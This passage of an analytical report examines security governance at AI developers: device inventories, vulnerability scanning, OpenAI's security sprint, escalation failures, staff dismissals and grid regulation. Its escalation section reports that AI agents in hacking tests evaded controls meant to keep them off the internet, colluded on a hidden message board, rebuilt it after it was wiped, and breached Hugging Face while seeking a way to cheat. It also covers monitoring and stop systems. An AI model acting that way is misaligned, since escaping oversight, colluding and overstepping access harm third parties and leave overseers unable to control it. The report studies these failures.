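OpenAI fixed its side of the problem about 14 hours after the first report and later paid the researchers $6,500. It pointed out that its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, explicitly excluded testing the forum. That exclusion was reasonable, because OpenAI can't permit strangers to attack another company's servers. But the link between the forum and employees' accounts was OpenAI's responsibility wherever the forum was hosted. Either nobody at the company was in charge of that link, or whoever was in charge missed the flaw.

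In an interview for *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026), Erik Avakian, a former CISO for the state of Pennsylvania, advises security chiefs to look for such links by starting with the credential that a coding agent uses, then working out which repositories it can read, which it can change and what other systems it can reach. If nobody can answer quickly, he says, that is probably the first thing to fix. An inventory that lists only laptops and phones would miss the employee's Codex connection.

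Business software can also expose a developer. In October 2026 Cathedral, a startup founded by former members of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, announced that it had got into Anthropic's systems through flaws in other companies' products. It said its AI agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages in less than 12 hours.

Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but told the Washington Post that Cathedral had reached only a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems. It said Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to a supplier's. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, the company said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had shut off access the same day. It had no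 evidence that anyone else had used the flaws. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* adds that the intrusion exposed contact details and basic account records of some customers and partners, but no source code or weights. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking its bug bounty programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done.

The two accounts differ more in emphasis than in fact, and both sides had commercial reasons for what they emphasized. Cathedral sells cyber operations to the US government, and Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. Anthropic said it detected "some" of the activity, so it is unclear how much it missed.

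Sensitive research can leak even if the weights are safe. Cathedral said it had reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models, according to The Indian Express. If researchers discuss their methods in a messaging system, the security of their research depends partly on the security of that system and everything connected to it. Yet a sales or personnel department often chooses its own software, and a security team may review a product only once, before the purchase. After the purchase, someone has to keep deciding what each product may connect to.

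### Employees with valid access

Device and account checks can confirm that an approved person is using an approved machine, but they don't stop that person from stealing. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee accused of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. Thiergart, apparently referring to the same case, mentioned more than 500 documents on chip design.

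The Indian Express account does not say whose computer he used. If it was Google's, a device check would have let him through. If it was his own, the check might have blocked it, but he could have kept reading the same documents on his work computer.

Stopping such an employee requires narrower access and monitoring for unusual copying. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation, or limiting how much any one person or system can see, as the central principle for protecting research insights. Thiergart argues that the extreme form common in US government programmes would reduce AI developers' productivity too much. Both may be right, since a developer can separate its most valuable projects without adopting an intelligence agency's rules. But a CISO can't judge alone which researchers need to see each other's work, so the head of research has to take part in that decision.

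Well-managed devices also fail against the strongest attackers. RAND cites an operation that used four previously unknown flaws to put spyware on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a cybersecurity company. No update policy could have helped, because no updates yet fixed those flaws. Device management works best against criminals and careless habits, so it is a poor substitute for keeping the weights off staff devices.

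### The remedies and who must approve them

It is technically simple to block the 600 devices by setting the company's sign-in system to accept only managed devices. By the next morning, none of the 600 would be able to sign in. Contractors would miss deadlines, new colleagues from the acquired company would be unable to work, and some of the 40 researchers might lose access to experiments in progress. The change therefore needs approval from people outside the security team.

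The developer can start with the systems that lead to the weights, where the fewest people have access and a theft would do the most damage. The head of research has to agree to the disruption there, or the accountable executive has to overrule them. The legal and purchasing departments may need to arrange new contracts that require contractors to use laptops supplied by the developer. The executive who now runs the acquired company should agree to a date for replacing its laptops.

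| Remedy | Who does the work | Who should approve it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to sensitive systems only from managed devices | IT department and sign-in team | CISO and head of research | Some staff lose access until they switch devices |
| Weights on secure servers only | Infrastructure engineers | Head of research | No local copies for quick experiments |
| Separate, limited accounts for coding agents | Engineering and security teams | Head of engineering | Agents can do less without asking |
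| Limits on what business software can reach | Security team | Head of the department that uses it, with a right of refusal for the CISO | Slower purchases and fewer connections |
| Exceptions with an owner and an end date | Security team keeps the register | Risk owner for the system concerned | Staff have to ask again |

RAND asks for server-only storage of weights from SL2 upwards, so a developer with weights on even one laptop hasn't fully met SL2, let alone SL3. A developer can phase in RAND's SL3 controls, and the accountable executive decides which come first. Matching the device lists is a good candidate because a company can't apply the other controls to machines it hasn't found.

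A developer that wants to keep a coding agent away from its training code may have to move that code into a separate repository. Plumb explains that GitHub's permissions apply to a whole repository, so an agent that can read one folder can read all of them. Engineers who like having everything in one place will probably object to the move, and a security team usually can't make them do it.

Exceptions are the easiest to fix. The researcher with the old laptop can have a 30-day exception, with the head of research named as its owner. On day 31, the sign-in system automatically blocks the laptop unless the head of research has signed a renewal and given a reason.

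## Why does vulnerability scanning stay ad hoc?

Once a company knows which machines it has, it still has to find out which ones run flawed software. It does this with vulnerability scanning, which automatically checks systems for known weaknesses. A typical scanner contacts each machine on a list, identifies its software and compares the versions with public catalogues of flaws. Scanning is cheap, and a security team rarely needs anyone's permission to do it. Fixing the flaws is harder because it interrupts other people's work.

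In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes asking ChatGPT to check his personal website. It found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and spent an hour fixing them, which included moving the site to a different hosting service. Brockman could approve all of that himself, but an engineer who wanted to move a company's website would probably have to wait for a meeting to get approval.

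### From a finding to a repair

Before anyone can scan the storage server whose patch would halt a training run for 48 hours, the server has to appear in the asset inventory with a named owner. The scan reports the flaw, probably along with hundreds of others. The security team then triages the findings by removing duplicates and false alarms and ranking the rest by how much harm an intruder could do with them. A flaw on a server full of checkpoints belongs near the top, well above the same flaw on a screen that gives visitors directions.

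The team assigns the finding to the server's owner, who confirms that it is theirs and gets a deadline, perhaps seven days for a serious flaw and 90 for a trivial one. After the storage engineers install the patch, someone else checks the running server, because a patch can sit in the code repository for weeks without reaching the machine. If the head of research won't stop the training run before the deadline, the risk owner has to sign a risk acceptance, and the finding reopens when that acceptance expires. The cycle repeats on a schedule and whenever someone announces a serious new flaw.

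Scanning becomes ad hoc when a company lacks a complete inventory of its machines, a scanning schedule, or a deadline for fixing flaws that someone must answer for. With an incomplete inventory, the team scans only the machines it knows about. Without a schedule, it scans when a customer, an auditor or a worrying news story prompts it to. A missing deadline is easier to overlook because the scans still run every night, but the same flaws appear in the reports month after month. Much the same happens when there is a deadline but nobody has to answer for missing it.

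Vulnerability scanning stays ad hoc partly because a scan creates a dated record of what the company knew, and executives who are safer not asking will want to avoid that record. Signed risk acceptance can help by giving an executive a defensible way to leave a flaw open for a while. It works only if the board judges executives who accept a risk for good reasons less harshly than those who never learned of it.

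Occasional scans also leave more unchecked than they used to. Monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures in The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026). At August's rate, more than 30,000 vulnerabilities would be disclosed between quarterly scans. Most will affect software that a given company doesn't use, but the company has to check to find out which.

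### Why research clusters escape the scans

Companies often exempt training clusters from vulnerability scanning, even though these clusters hold the model weights. They usually cite uptime, custom software and tools that change quickly. These are real problems, but they justify different exemptions.

A large training run spreads one calculation over thousands of chips that must stay synchronized, so restarting a single machine can stall the rest. Researchers then lose any progress since the last checkpoint, and the hardware sits idle. Even a scan can cause trouble if it puts unexpected traffic on a network tuned for one job. But long runs also stop when hardware fails, and a head of research could agree in advance that engineers will install any waiting patches at the next such stop, which would add fairly little downtime.

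A scanner that relies on public catalogues of known flaws can't recognise a flaw in training code that the company wrote itself. Engineers may also have modified a public tool so heavily that its version number no longer reliably shows which known flaws it has. The scanner then reports nothing, which looks the same on a chart as a clean result. People or AI models have to read the code to find these flaws.

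Researchers also try new tools all the time, often in environments they build for one experiment and then delete. A monthly scan has about a one in ten chance of catching an environment that exists for three days. The security team can address this by scanning the templates researchers use to build these environments.

Uptime can justify postponing a repair, but it is a poor reason to skip scanning. The other two problems need a different kind of check. A blanket exemption also makes the company's figures misleading. When a security team reports that it scanned 98 percent of the systems "in scope", a director should ask whether that includes the training cluster.

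The case for exempting clusters got weaker in October 2026. In a single run, OpenAI's AI agents found 948 working ways for an ordinary user to take full control of a widely used version of Linux, the operating system that training clusters generally run, at a cost of about $1,280 each. The Indian Express quotes OpenAI's conclusion that defenders should now treat an ordinary account on an out-of-date system as equivalent to full control, at least if a well-resourced attacker holds it. Many researchers have ordinary accounts on a cluster. If the cluster goes unpatched, rules about which researchers may read the weights offer little protection against an attacker who steals one of their accounts.

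### How four good figures make a bad one

Suppose a developer has inventoried 80 percent of its systems and scans 90 percent of those. Its engineers fix 75 percent of the serious findings on time, and 95 percent of the fixes reach the running systems. A board that saw these four figures on a slide might conclude that the company was doing about 85 percent of what it should, because that is their average. But a weakness has to get through every step before anyone closes it, so the figures multiply:

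0.80 × 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.95 = 0.513

The company closes about 51 percent of its serious weaknesses. The table follows 1,000 of them through the cycle. For each step, the last column gives the overall share the company would close if it did that step perfectly and changed nothing else.

| Step | Success rate | Weaknesses left in the cycle | Weaknesses lost at this step | Overall share closed if this step were perfect |
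|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system is in the inventory | 80% | 800 | 200 | 64% |
| The team scans the system | 90% | 720 | 80 | 57% |
| Engineers fix the finding on time | 75% | 540 | 180 | 68% |
| The fix reaches the running system | 95% | 513 | 27 | 54% |

Scanning every known system would raise the result by less than six percentage points, compared with 13 for completing the inventory and 17 for fixing every finding on time. A security team can increase scanning largely on its own, but fixing findings on time requires other departments to interrupt their work, and completing the inventory requires them to disclose machines they haven't reported. A CISO who lacks authority over those departments will tend to spend the budget on a better scanner.

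The calculation assumes that machines outside the inventory have as many weaknesses, on average, as machines inside it. That is probably optimistic, since forgotten machines don't get patched. If the missing machines had twice as many weaknesses each, the company would close only about 43 percent. The calculation also assumes that a scan finds every serious weakness on the systems it covers. If scans miss some, the result would be lower still. However, the company may have inventoried its most valuable systems first, in which case the 51 percent could include most of the flaws that matter. Some of the late findings will also get fixed eventually.

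### Equifax in 2017

Equifax, one of the three largest credit reporting companies in the United States, sent out a warning about a flaw and scanned for it, but did not fix it. Thieves used the flaw to steal personal data in 2017. The House Oversight Committee's *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018) reports that the theft affected 148 million people, or 56 percent of American adults.

On 8 March 2017 the US government's computer emergency team warned the public about a flaw in Apache Struts, a common tool for building websites. Two days later, an outsider scanned Equifax's systems and found the flaw in the portal where consumers dispute mistakes in their credit reports.

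Equifax's own search for the flaw went worse. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, reviewed company documents and interviewed those involved. According to its report *Data Protection* (2018), Equifax sent the warning to its systems administrators, but the mailing list was out of date and the people who should have installed the patch never received it. The company scanned its network about a week after the warning, but the scan did not detect the flaw on the portal.

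Inside Equifax, both failures could look like successes, because the notice had gone out and the scan had not flagged the portal. The thieves began taking data on 13 May, more than nine weeks after the warning. If Equifax had kept a list of every system that ran Struts, with an owner who had to confirm each repair, someone could have noticed at any point in those nine weeks that nobody had confirmed the portal's repair. After the breach, the company told GAO that it was introducing a process that included confirming repairs.

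The Equifax theft lasted about 76 days. The company had a device that inspected network traffic for attacks, but a digital certificate it needed had expired, so encrypted traffic passed through unchecked. An administrator renewed the certificate on 29 July and then recognised signs of an intrusion. GAO says the certificate had lapsed about ten months before the breach. The House committee says 19 months in *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), and adds that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains. Each certificate states its expiry date, and although one lapse might be an employee's oversight, more than 300 suggest that nobody was responsible for renewals.

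The committee's staff spent 14 months on the case and called the breach "entirely preventable". They found that Equifax had no clear lines of authority in its IT management, which left a gap between the people who wrote security policy and the people who ran the systems. As a result, the company couldn't carry out security measures fully or on time. The chief security officer did tell the chief executive about the attack two days after its discovery, but there seems to have been no working reporting line for routine maintenance.

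This finding on accountability is less certain than the story of the notice and the scan. Equifax's own officials admitted that the mailing list was out of date and that the scan failed, and they had little reason to invent either. The accountability finding is a judgement that the committee's Republican staff made with hindsight, whereas the four main factors GAO lists are all technical or procedural. Carrier Management (2018) reported Equifax's complaint that the House report contained "significant inaccuracies" and that the company had too little time to review it, though Equifax supported many of the recommendations. The committee's and GAO's explanations are reasonably compatible, because each of GAO's technical failures was a task that someone should have been responsible for.

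### OpenAI's sprint

OpenAI tried to put most of the cycle in place quickly in 2026. After its AI agents broke into another company's systems in July, it declared an internal "code red" and began what it calls a security sprint. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* says that more than 250 people from its security, research and product teams worked across more than 100 service areas. The sprint took precedence over everything except critical business operations. This is the company's own account, which also promotes its products and explains how to apply to use its security models.

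On the first day, OpenAI teams closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues. The company had only begun to list its systems and was still gathering existing findings into one backlog, so it probably already knew about at least some of the 53. If so, teams had lacked permission to put those repairs ahead of other work.

Finding the right owner for each issue took longer. At first, employees had to find the responsible team themselves. OpenAI then gave its AI agents records of which team ran which service, left the unclear cases to people, and raised the share of accepted assignments to 90.6 percent. Even with the whole company paying attention, nearly one assignment in ten still failed. OpenAI also warns that assigning an issue to a team doesn't mean the team has acknowledged it, a distinction Equifax missed when it relied on a mailing list.

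During triage, OpenAI identified 37 percent of findings as duplicates, and it stopped sending issues to teams until it got better at spotting duplicates. Its agents also tried to reproduce the findings on running copies of the software and succeeded with 19.5 percent. The rest weren't necessarily harmless, since some tests failed only because the copy lacked a component that the real system had. OpenAI puts the rate of false alarms after this testing at 0.81 percent.

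Codex wrote all of the patches, people reviewed consequential changes, and engineers had to undo only 0.53 percent of the fixes. But follow-up checks found that some patches engineers had merged into the code were not live across the company's machines. OpenAI doesn't say how large this gap was. It expanded its checks but kept the automatic reopening of issues switched off while it worked out how to allow for normal deployment delays, so for now a person has to follow up when a supposedly finished repair is missing.

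These figures describe how well OpenAI handled the findings it processed. The account omits the total number of findings, the number still open and any figure for missed deadlines, so outsiders can't calculate OpenAI's equivalent of the 51 percent. It also doesn't specify whether the clusters that hold the weights were among the 100 service areas.

### Is a sprint ad hoc too?

Like ad hoc scanning, a security sprint starts in response to an alarming event, relies on borrowed staff, and ends. For a few weeks, the security team has authority it usually lacks, because every manager has agreed that repairs come first. Once the engineers go back to their products, new flaws keep appearing and the old priorities return.

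OpenAI describes the sprint as only a starting point. It is building a "Defense Factory," in which AI agents continuously update the inventory, look for flaws, test whether they are real, find an owner and check the repair. Each pass uses what the agents learned in the last one. ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program* quotes a June statement from OpenAI that "vulnerability reports, on their own, do not protect anyone." Brockman likewise says that merely producing more findings for people to check is an "anti-goal," and he wants a shorter path from discovery to a live fix.

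The five stages that OpenAI has published are sensible and cover most of the cycle, but they include neither a deadline for repairs nor a signed acceptance of the risks that remain. Agents can probably work out which team runs a storage server, but they can't decide whether a training run should stop for 48 hours to patch it, and OpenAI's description doesn't identify who does. An issue could have an owner and a tested patch and still stay open indefinitely because nobody is obliged to install the patch.

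OpenAI then announced another sprint on 2 November 2026, according to Volný's *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí* (2026), a Czech news report. This time OpenAI's teams will work with Cathedral, the startup that had recently got into Anthropic's business systems. At the time, the work was still in preparation and had no results. OpenAI also raised its rewards for outside researchers to as much as $172,000 for an exceptional flaw, which should give the same teams more flaws to fix.

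Press accounts differ on how much staff time the earlier sprint required. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Partners With Cathedral to Boost AI-Powered Cyber Defences* reports that OpenAI allocated a quarter of its product engineers to it, much as an unnamed source had told Reuters. TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* describes a request for a quarter of OpenAI's developers to set aside some time. The difference matters because a company can't keep a quarter of its engineers off its products for long, though it can keep asking them for a few hours a week.

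Outside testers may find flaws that routine checks miss, so a second sprint doesn't prove that the continuous system has failed. The age of the urgent issues they find will be better evidence. If most are new, the Defense Factory is probably keeping up. If many had been in the backlog since the summer, OpenAI has found a quicker way to discover flaws but still needs an emergency to get them fixed.

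## Why do warnings fail to reach someone who can act?

Employees often notice a security problem before any executive does. They then have to escalate it, which means passing it up to someone with the authority to deal with it. Escalation can fail because the warning never reaches that person, as with the chief executive who heard nothing about the unpatched storage server. It can also fail after the warning arrives, if the person who receives it has no obligation to answer. Both failures seem to have happened at OpenAI before its AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

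### Who knew what before the breach

During internal tests of their hacking ability, the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, shared what they learned on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for a way to cheat. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and a longer OpenAI technical report, both published on 26 August 2026.

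| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw forbidden internet access | Training and testing went on |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced a security alert to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board to move through the network | They advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that a shared software service was compromised, but their leaders were unaware of the message board | Staff took the service offline, fixed the flaws they knew of and rebuilt it |
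| 7 July | The leaders still didn't know what the agents' communication meant | Hacking tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Nobody knew that agents were inside Hugging Face's systems | The tests continued |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a breach the day before, and OpenAI didn't know its own agents were behind it | OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A new alert led staff to unusual activity in a test | They began stopping the tests |
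| 20 July | Investigators found stolen credentials that matched Hugging Face's findings | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

The 27 June warning is the hardest to explain. A research team that saw something odd in May may have had few dealings with security staff, but the June warning began as a security alert. On-call staff knew about the message board eight days before the leaders of the July response failed to recognise it. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing the practices that shaped its response.

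A hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so the on-call staff who let the test run may understandably have taken a serious alarm as a sign that it was working. Someone still had to ask whether the agents were attacking only what they had permission to attack.

In July the responders fixed the problem their leaders could see, a set of flaws in one piece of software. Rebuilding that software also happened to wipe the message board. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. A leader who knew that agents had been cooperating for weeks would have had good reason to delay the restart.

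An earlier warning might not have been enough, because the agents later used flaws that nobody had known about. Keeping the tests switched off would have been enough, at least for a while. OpenAI concedes in its summary that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, which admits a failure. The technical report says "could have", which admits only a missed opportunity. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) quotes the technical report's wording.

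The public account of the warnings in May and June still comes mostly from OpenAI, and outsiders have little to check it against. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings. It also brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour, but it asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

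*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the breach led OpenAI to begin a security sprint and pause some of its training, and that members of Congress cited the breach when they introduced a bill on shutting down dangerous models.

### Warnings that arrived

Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees told the New York Times that the executives added no new security measures. The Times story appears in DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*.

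In this case, the warning reached people who could act, and they decided not to. Their reply gave a reason, as a risk acceptance should, but there is no sign that anyone signed to accept the risk or set a date to review it.

The employees seem to have been right about the weakness. OpenAI was already monitoring models' written reasoning for signs of trouble during many training runs, but not during the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. It believes its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got in.

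The emails warrant caution because the employees are anonymous and the Times, which saw the messages, is suing OpenAI over copyright. Executives also receive many warnings that come to nothing, and reporters rarely write about those. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

Those channels need someone with the time to read what comes in. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites Reuters sources who say that OpenAI often runs many tests at once, which produce so much data that staff sometimes struggle to keep up. Staff also need to know who has to reply. Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the CISO, make many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman is not closely involved. When two people share these decisions, each can reasonably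 assume that the other has dealt with an email.

People outside the company have had similar trouble. In September 2026 the Objective-See Foundation, a security non-profit, used OpenAI's bug bounty programme to report a flaw that could expose a user's ChatGPT conversations. DT Next reports that little happened until Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. They were responsive, and OpenAI fixed the flaw. A reporting channel should also work for people who have no friends at the company.

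### Stopping a run and restarting it

OpenAI is now writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. In August the company was still working out which behaviours should trigger an escalation, and had promised to clarify who makes the main decisions.

OpenAI's most severe alerts now page researchers and security staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity that triggered it.

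This reverses what happened on 27 June, when the test continued because nobody had decided to stop it. Staff had confirmed that the activity behind that alert was real, so the new rule would have required a pause if the alert had counted as severe. Whoever defines "severe" therefore has a lot of power over whether a test pauses.

The rule also gives on-call staff limited authority to stop a run. An engineer who halts an expensive run overnight is in a much safer position if the company expects a pause than if it merely allows one. OpenAI has been working on ending tests automatically when nobody answers the page. By November it also had a central system that can stop a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

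OpenAI's new monitoring system has shown encouraging early results. When OpenAI replayed the July activity through it, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* also describes a real case from September, when a model reached the internet during training. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

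The replay is weaker evidence than the September case, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the breach. A review in September also found other unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed, so staff couldn't have escalated it however good the rules were.

Restarting a model is harder to govern than stopping it, because the people who want it back usually also present the evidence that it is safe. Before it disclosed the breach, OpenAI had suspended internal use of another model that got around its restrictions, then restored access weeks later with better monitoring. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that the company had no formal standard for that decision. OpenAI did have some evidence from replaying earlier misbehaviour. The new safeguards caught considerably more of it and missed only actions that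 the company judged low in severity. But it is easy to judge a result good enough when nobody has set the required standard beforehand.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The person who approves a restart would then at least have a document to sign.

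### The longer history at OpenAI

Some OpenAI employees were worried about security even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Staff took their concerns to top leaders and the board, five people told Reuters for the November 2026 story in The Indian Express. Some employees came away convinced that management was more interested in keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

They argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily, partly because the company kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. OpenAI says it has since restricted access to sensitive work, and one of the five agrees.

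In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model. Later that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, warned some board members in a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. If those channels held details of GPT-4, employees were right to question how widely the company shared information.

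Responding to the broader charge that management ignored its staff, a spokesperson said that OpenAI is one of the most targeted organisations in the world, that it invests heavily in security, and that its recent actions show the programme "doing its job". The five sources may also give a one-sided picture, because an employee who got a good answer has little reason to talk to a reporter. Still, Aschenbrenner's memo did reach directors. Directors can demand a written answer from the executives responsible for security, but Reuters doesn't report whether any director did so.

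OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Free Press Journal reports that he disputes this and says he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, also reports his claim that the leak was a pretext and that he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

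On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. A month earlier a news site had published details about the design of the company's Astra model, and OpenAI had started looking for the source. Its investigators suspected the three of leaking to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had worked on METR's review of the July breach. They asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal. These details come from *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times.

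OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders said the breach went beyond what the three had described in public, and that the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told the Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

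The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside OpenAI. Korbak was the company's main technical contact with METR. He says OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

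Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She also says that she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, that it never did, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. OpenAI says the access itself wasn't the problem. If she did make that request, it was another warning that nobody was required to answer.

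Outsiders can't tell which account is correct, since OpenAI has not published its evidence and says it generally keeps employment matters private. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but employees who can't tell which rule the three broke may well stay silent, whichever account is correct.

### Restricting information without silencing staff

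OpenAI has good reasons to control what its staff share. In the same month, federal prosecutors charged one of its engineers with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. But tighter controls also leave fewer people with enough information to recognise a problem, so a company that tightens them needs better ways for staff to raise warnings.

One remedy is to tell staff in advance what they may not share, so that they don't have to guess how management will react. In October Anthropic agreed to give METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's employees should share information with METR's staff except in certain categories, such as model architectures, which the company considers especially likely to leak. The three researchers' letter to OpenAI's leadership similarly urged the company to set out how staff may work with outside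 safety groups "so that no one has to guess". OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

A company can also publish reviewers' findings without revealing its secrets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. Readers therefore know that the company withheld some information and whether that affected the findings.

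Some warnings can't be given without revealing a secret. A researcher who thinks a new model design is dangerous has to describe the design, so someone inside the company must be cleared to hear all of it and must not report to the executive whose project is in question. A member of the board's safety committee could fill this role. The committee could also review the evidence before the company dismisses anyone who has recently raised a concern. A leaker might try to use this review to avoid dismissal, but the company could cut off the person's access during the review.

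Whistleblower laws are only a partial substitute. They generally protect employees from retaliation for reporting suspected lawbreaking, or in some cases serious danger, to particular recipients. A badly monitored test may not qualify as either, and an employee who picks the wrong recipient may lose the protection. Protection from retaliation also doesn't usually oblige an executive to fix the problem.

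The company has to create that obligation itself. It could require the executive who receives a security warning to reply within, say, five working days. An unanswered warning would then go to the board committee. An executive who decided to do nothing would have to record a risk acceptance. Under these rules, the two employees who wrote about monitoring might still have been told that the release came first, but an executive would have had to sign that answer and review it on a set date.

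## How do other high-risk sectors assign responsibility for security?

A company that makes its own rule about who must respond to a security warning can also drop that rule, much as Anthropic dropped its fixed commitment to pause. In several other industries, a government or an industry body makes the rule. Companies that run the US power grid, hold government secrets or supply the US military must each name a senior person responsible for security. These people have very different levels of authority, and some may be able to do little more than sign a form.

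### The electricity grid

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), traces the rules for the American grid to a 1965 blackout that cut power to more than 30 million people. The blackout led to the creation of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry body whose rules were voluntary at first. Some utilities didn't fully follow them, and NERC itself asked for legal powers. Congress granted those powers in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history.

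The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) has mandatory critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards. The standard on who is in charge of security, *CIP-003-9*, took effect on 1 April 2026, according to the *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that check whether utilities comply. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has already approved a successor in *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026).

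Each utility must identify a CIP Senior Manager by name and record any change within 30 days. ReliabilityFirst's *CIP low impact from the ground up* quotes NERC's definition of this manager as a "single senior management official with overall authority and responsibility" for implementing the standards. Every version of NERC's cybersecurity standards has required such a person. The federal regulator has said it wanted a clear line of authority and enough prominence for security.

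The senior manager must approve the utility's security policies at least every 15 months but doesn't have to certify that they work. For the most important systems, the policies must cover nine topics, including staff, physical security, incident response and vulnerability assessments.

Where the standards allow it, the senior manager can delegate specific actions. The utility then records who received the authority, for which actions and from what date, and the manager approves the record. With a record like this, the engineers with the unpatched storage server could have looked up who had the power to postpone the repair. A minor drawback is that existing delegations stay valid when a new senior manager takes over, so the newcomer may have to answer for a predecessor's arrangements.

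NERC or a regional body audits the utilities, which must keep their evidence for three years, and NERC can penalise those that fall short. The severity of a policy violation depends on missing topics and missed deadlines. An approval up to a month late falls in the lowest of four grades, and one more than three months late falls in the highest. A poor policy does not violate this part of the standard if it covers the required topics and the utility's manager approves it on time.

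The standard is also lenient about systems that could do less damage to the grid. Utilities don't need to keep an inventory of these systems or a list of their authorised users. An AI developer that borrowed this rule could have 600 laptops it didn't know about and still comply. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2019 government audit, which found that NERC's standards also didn't fully cover the practices that a leading standards organisation recommended.

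Even a well-defined role can be weak in practice. In ReliabilityFirst's *The role of the executive in CIP compliance* (2023), a compliance specialist compares the senior manager to a CISO for operational equipment and reminds executives that the definition calls for both authority and responsibility. The specialist has seen "too many" managers given the responsibility but too little authority to act. This is one person's experience, without figures, but it comes from a body that inspects utilities, and security chiefs at companies with no such rule make the same complaint.

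### Companies that hold classified material

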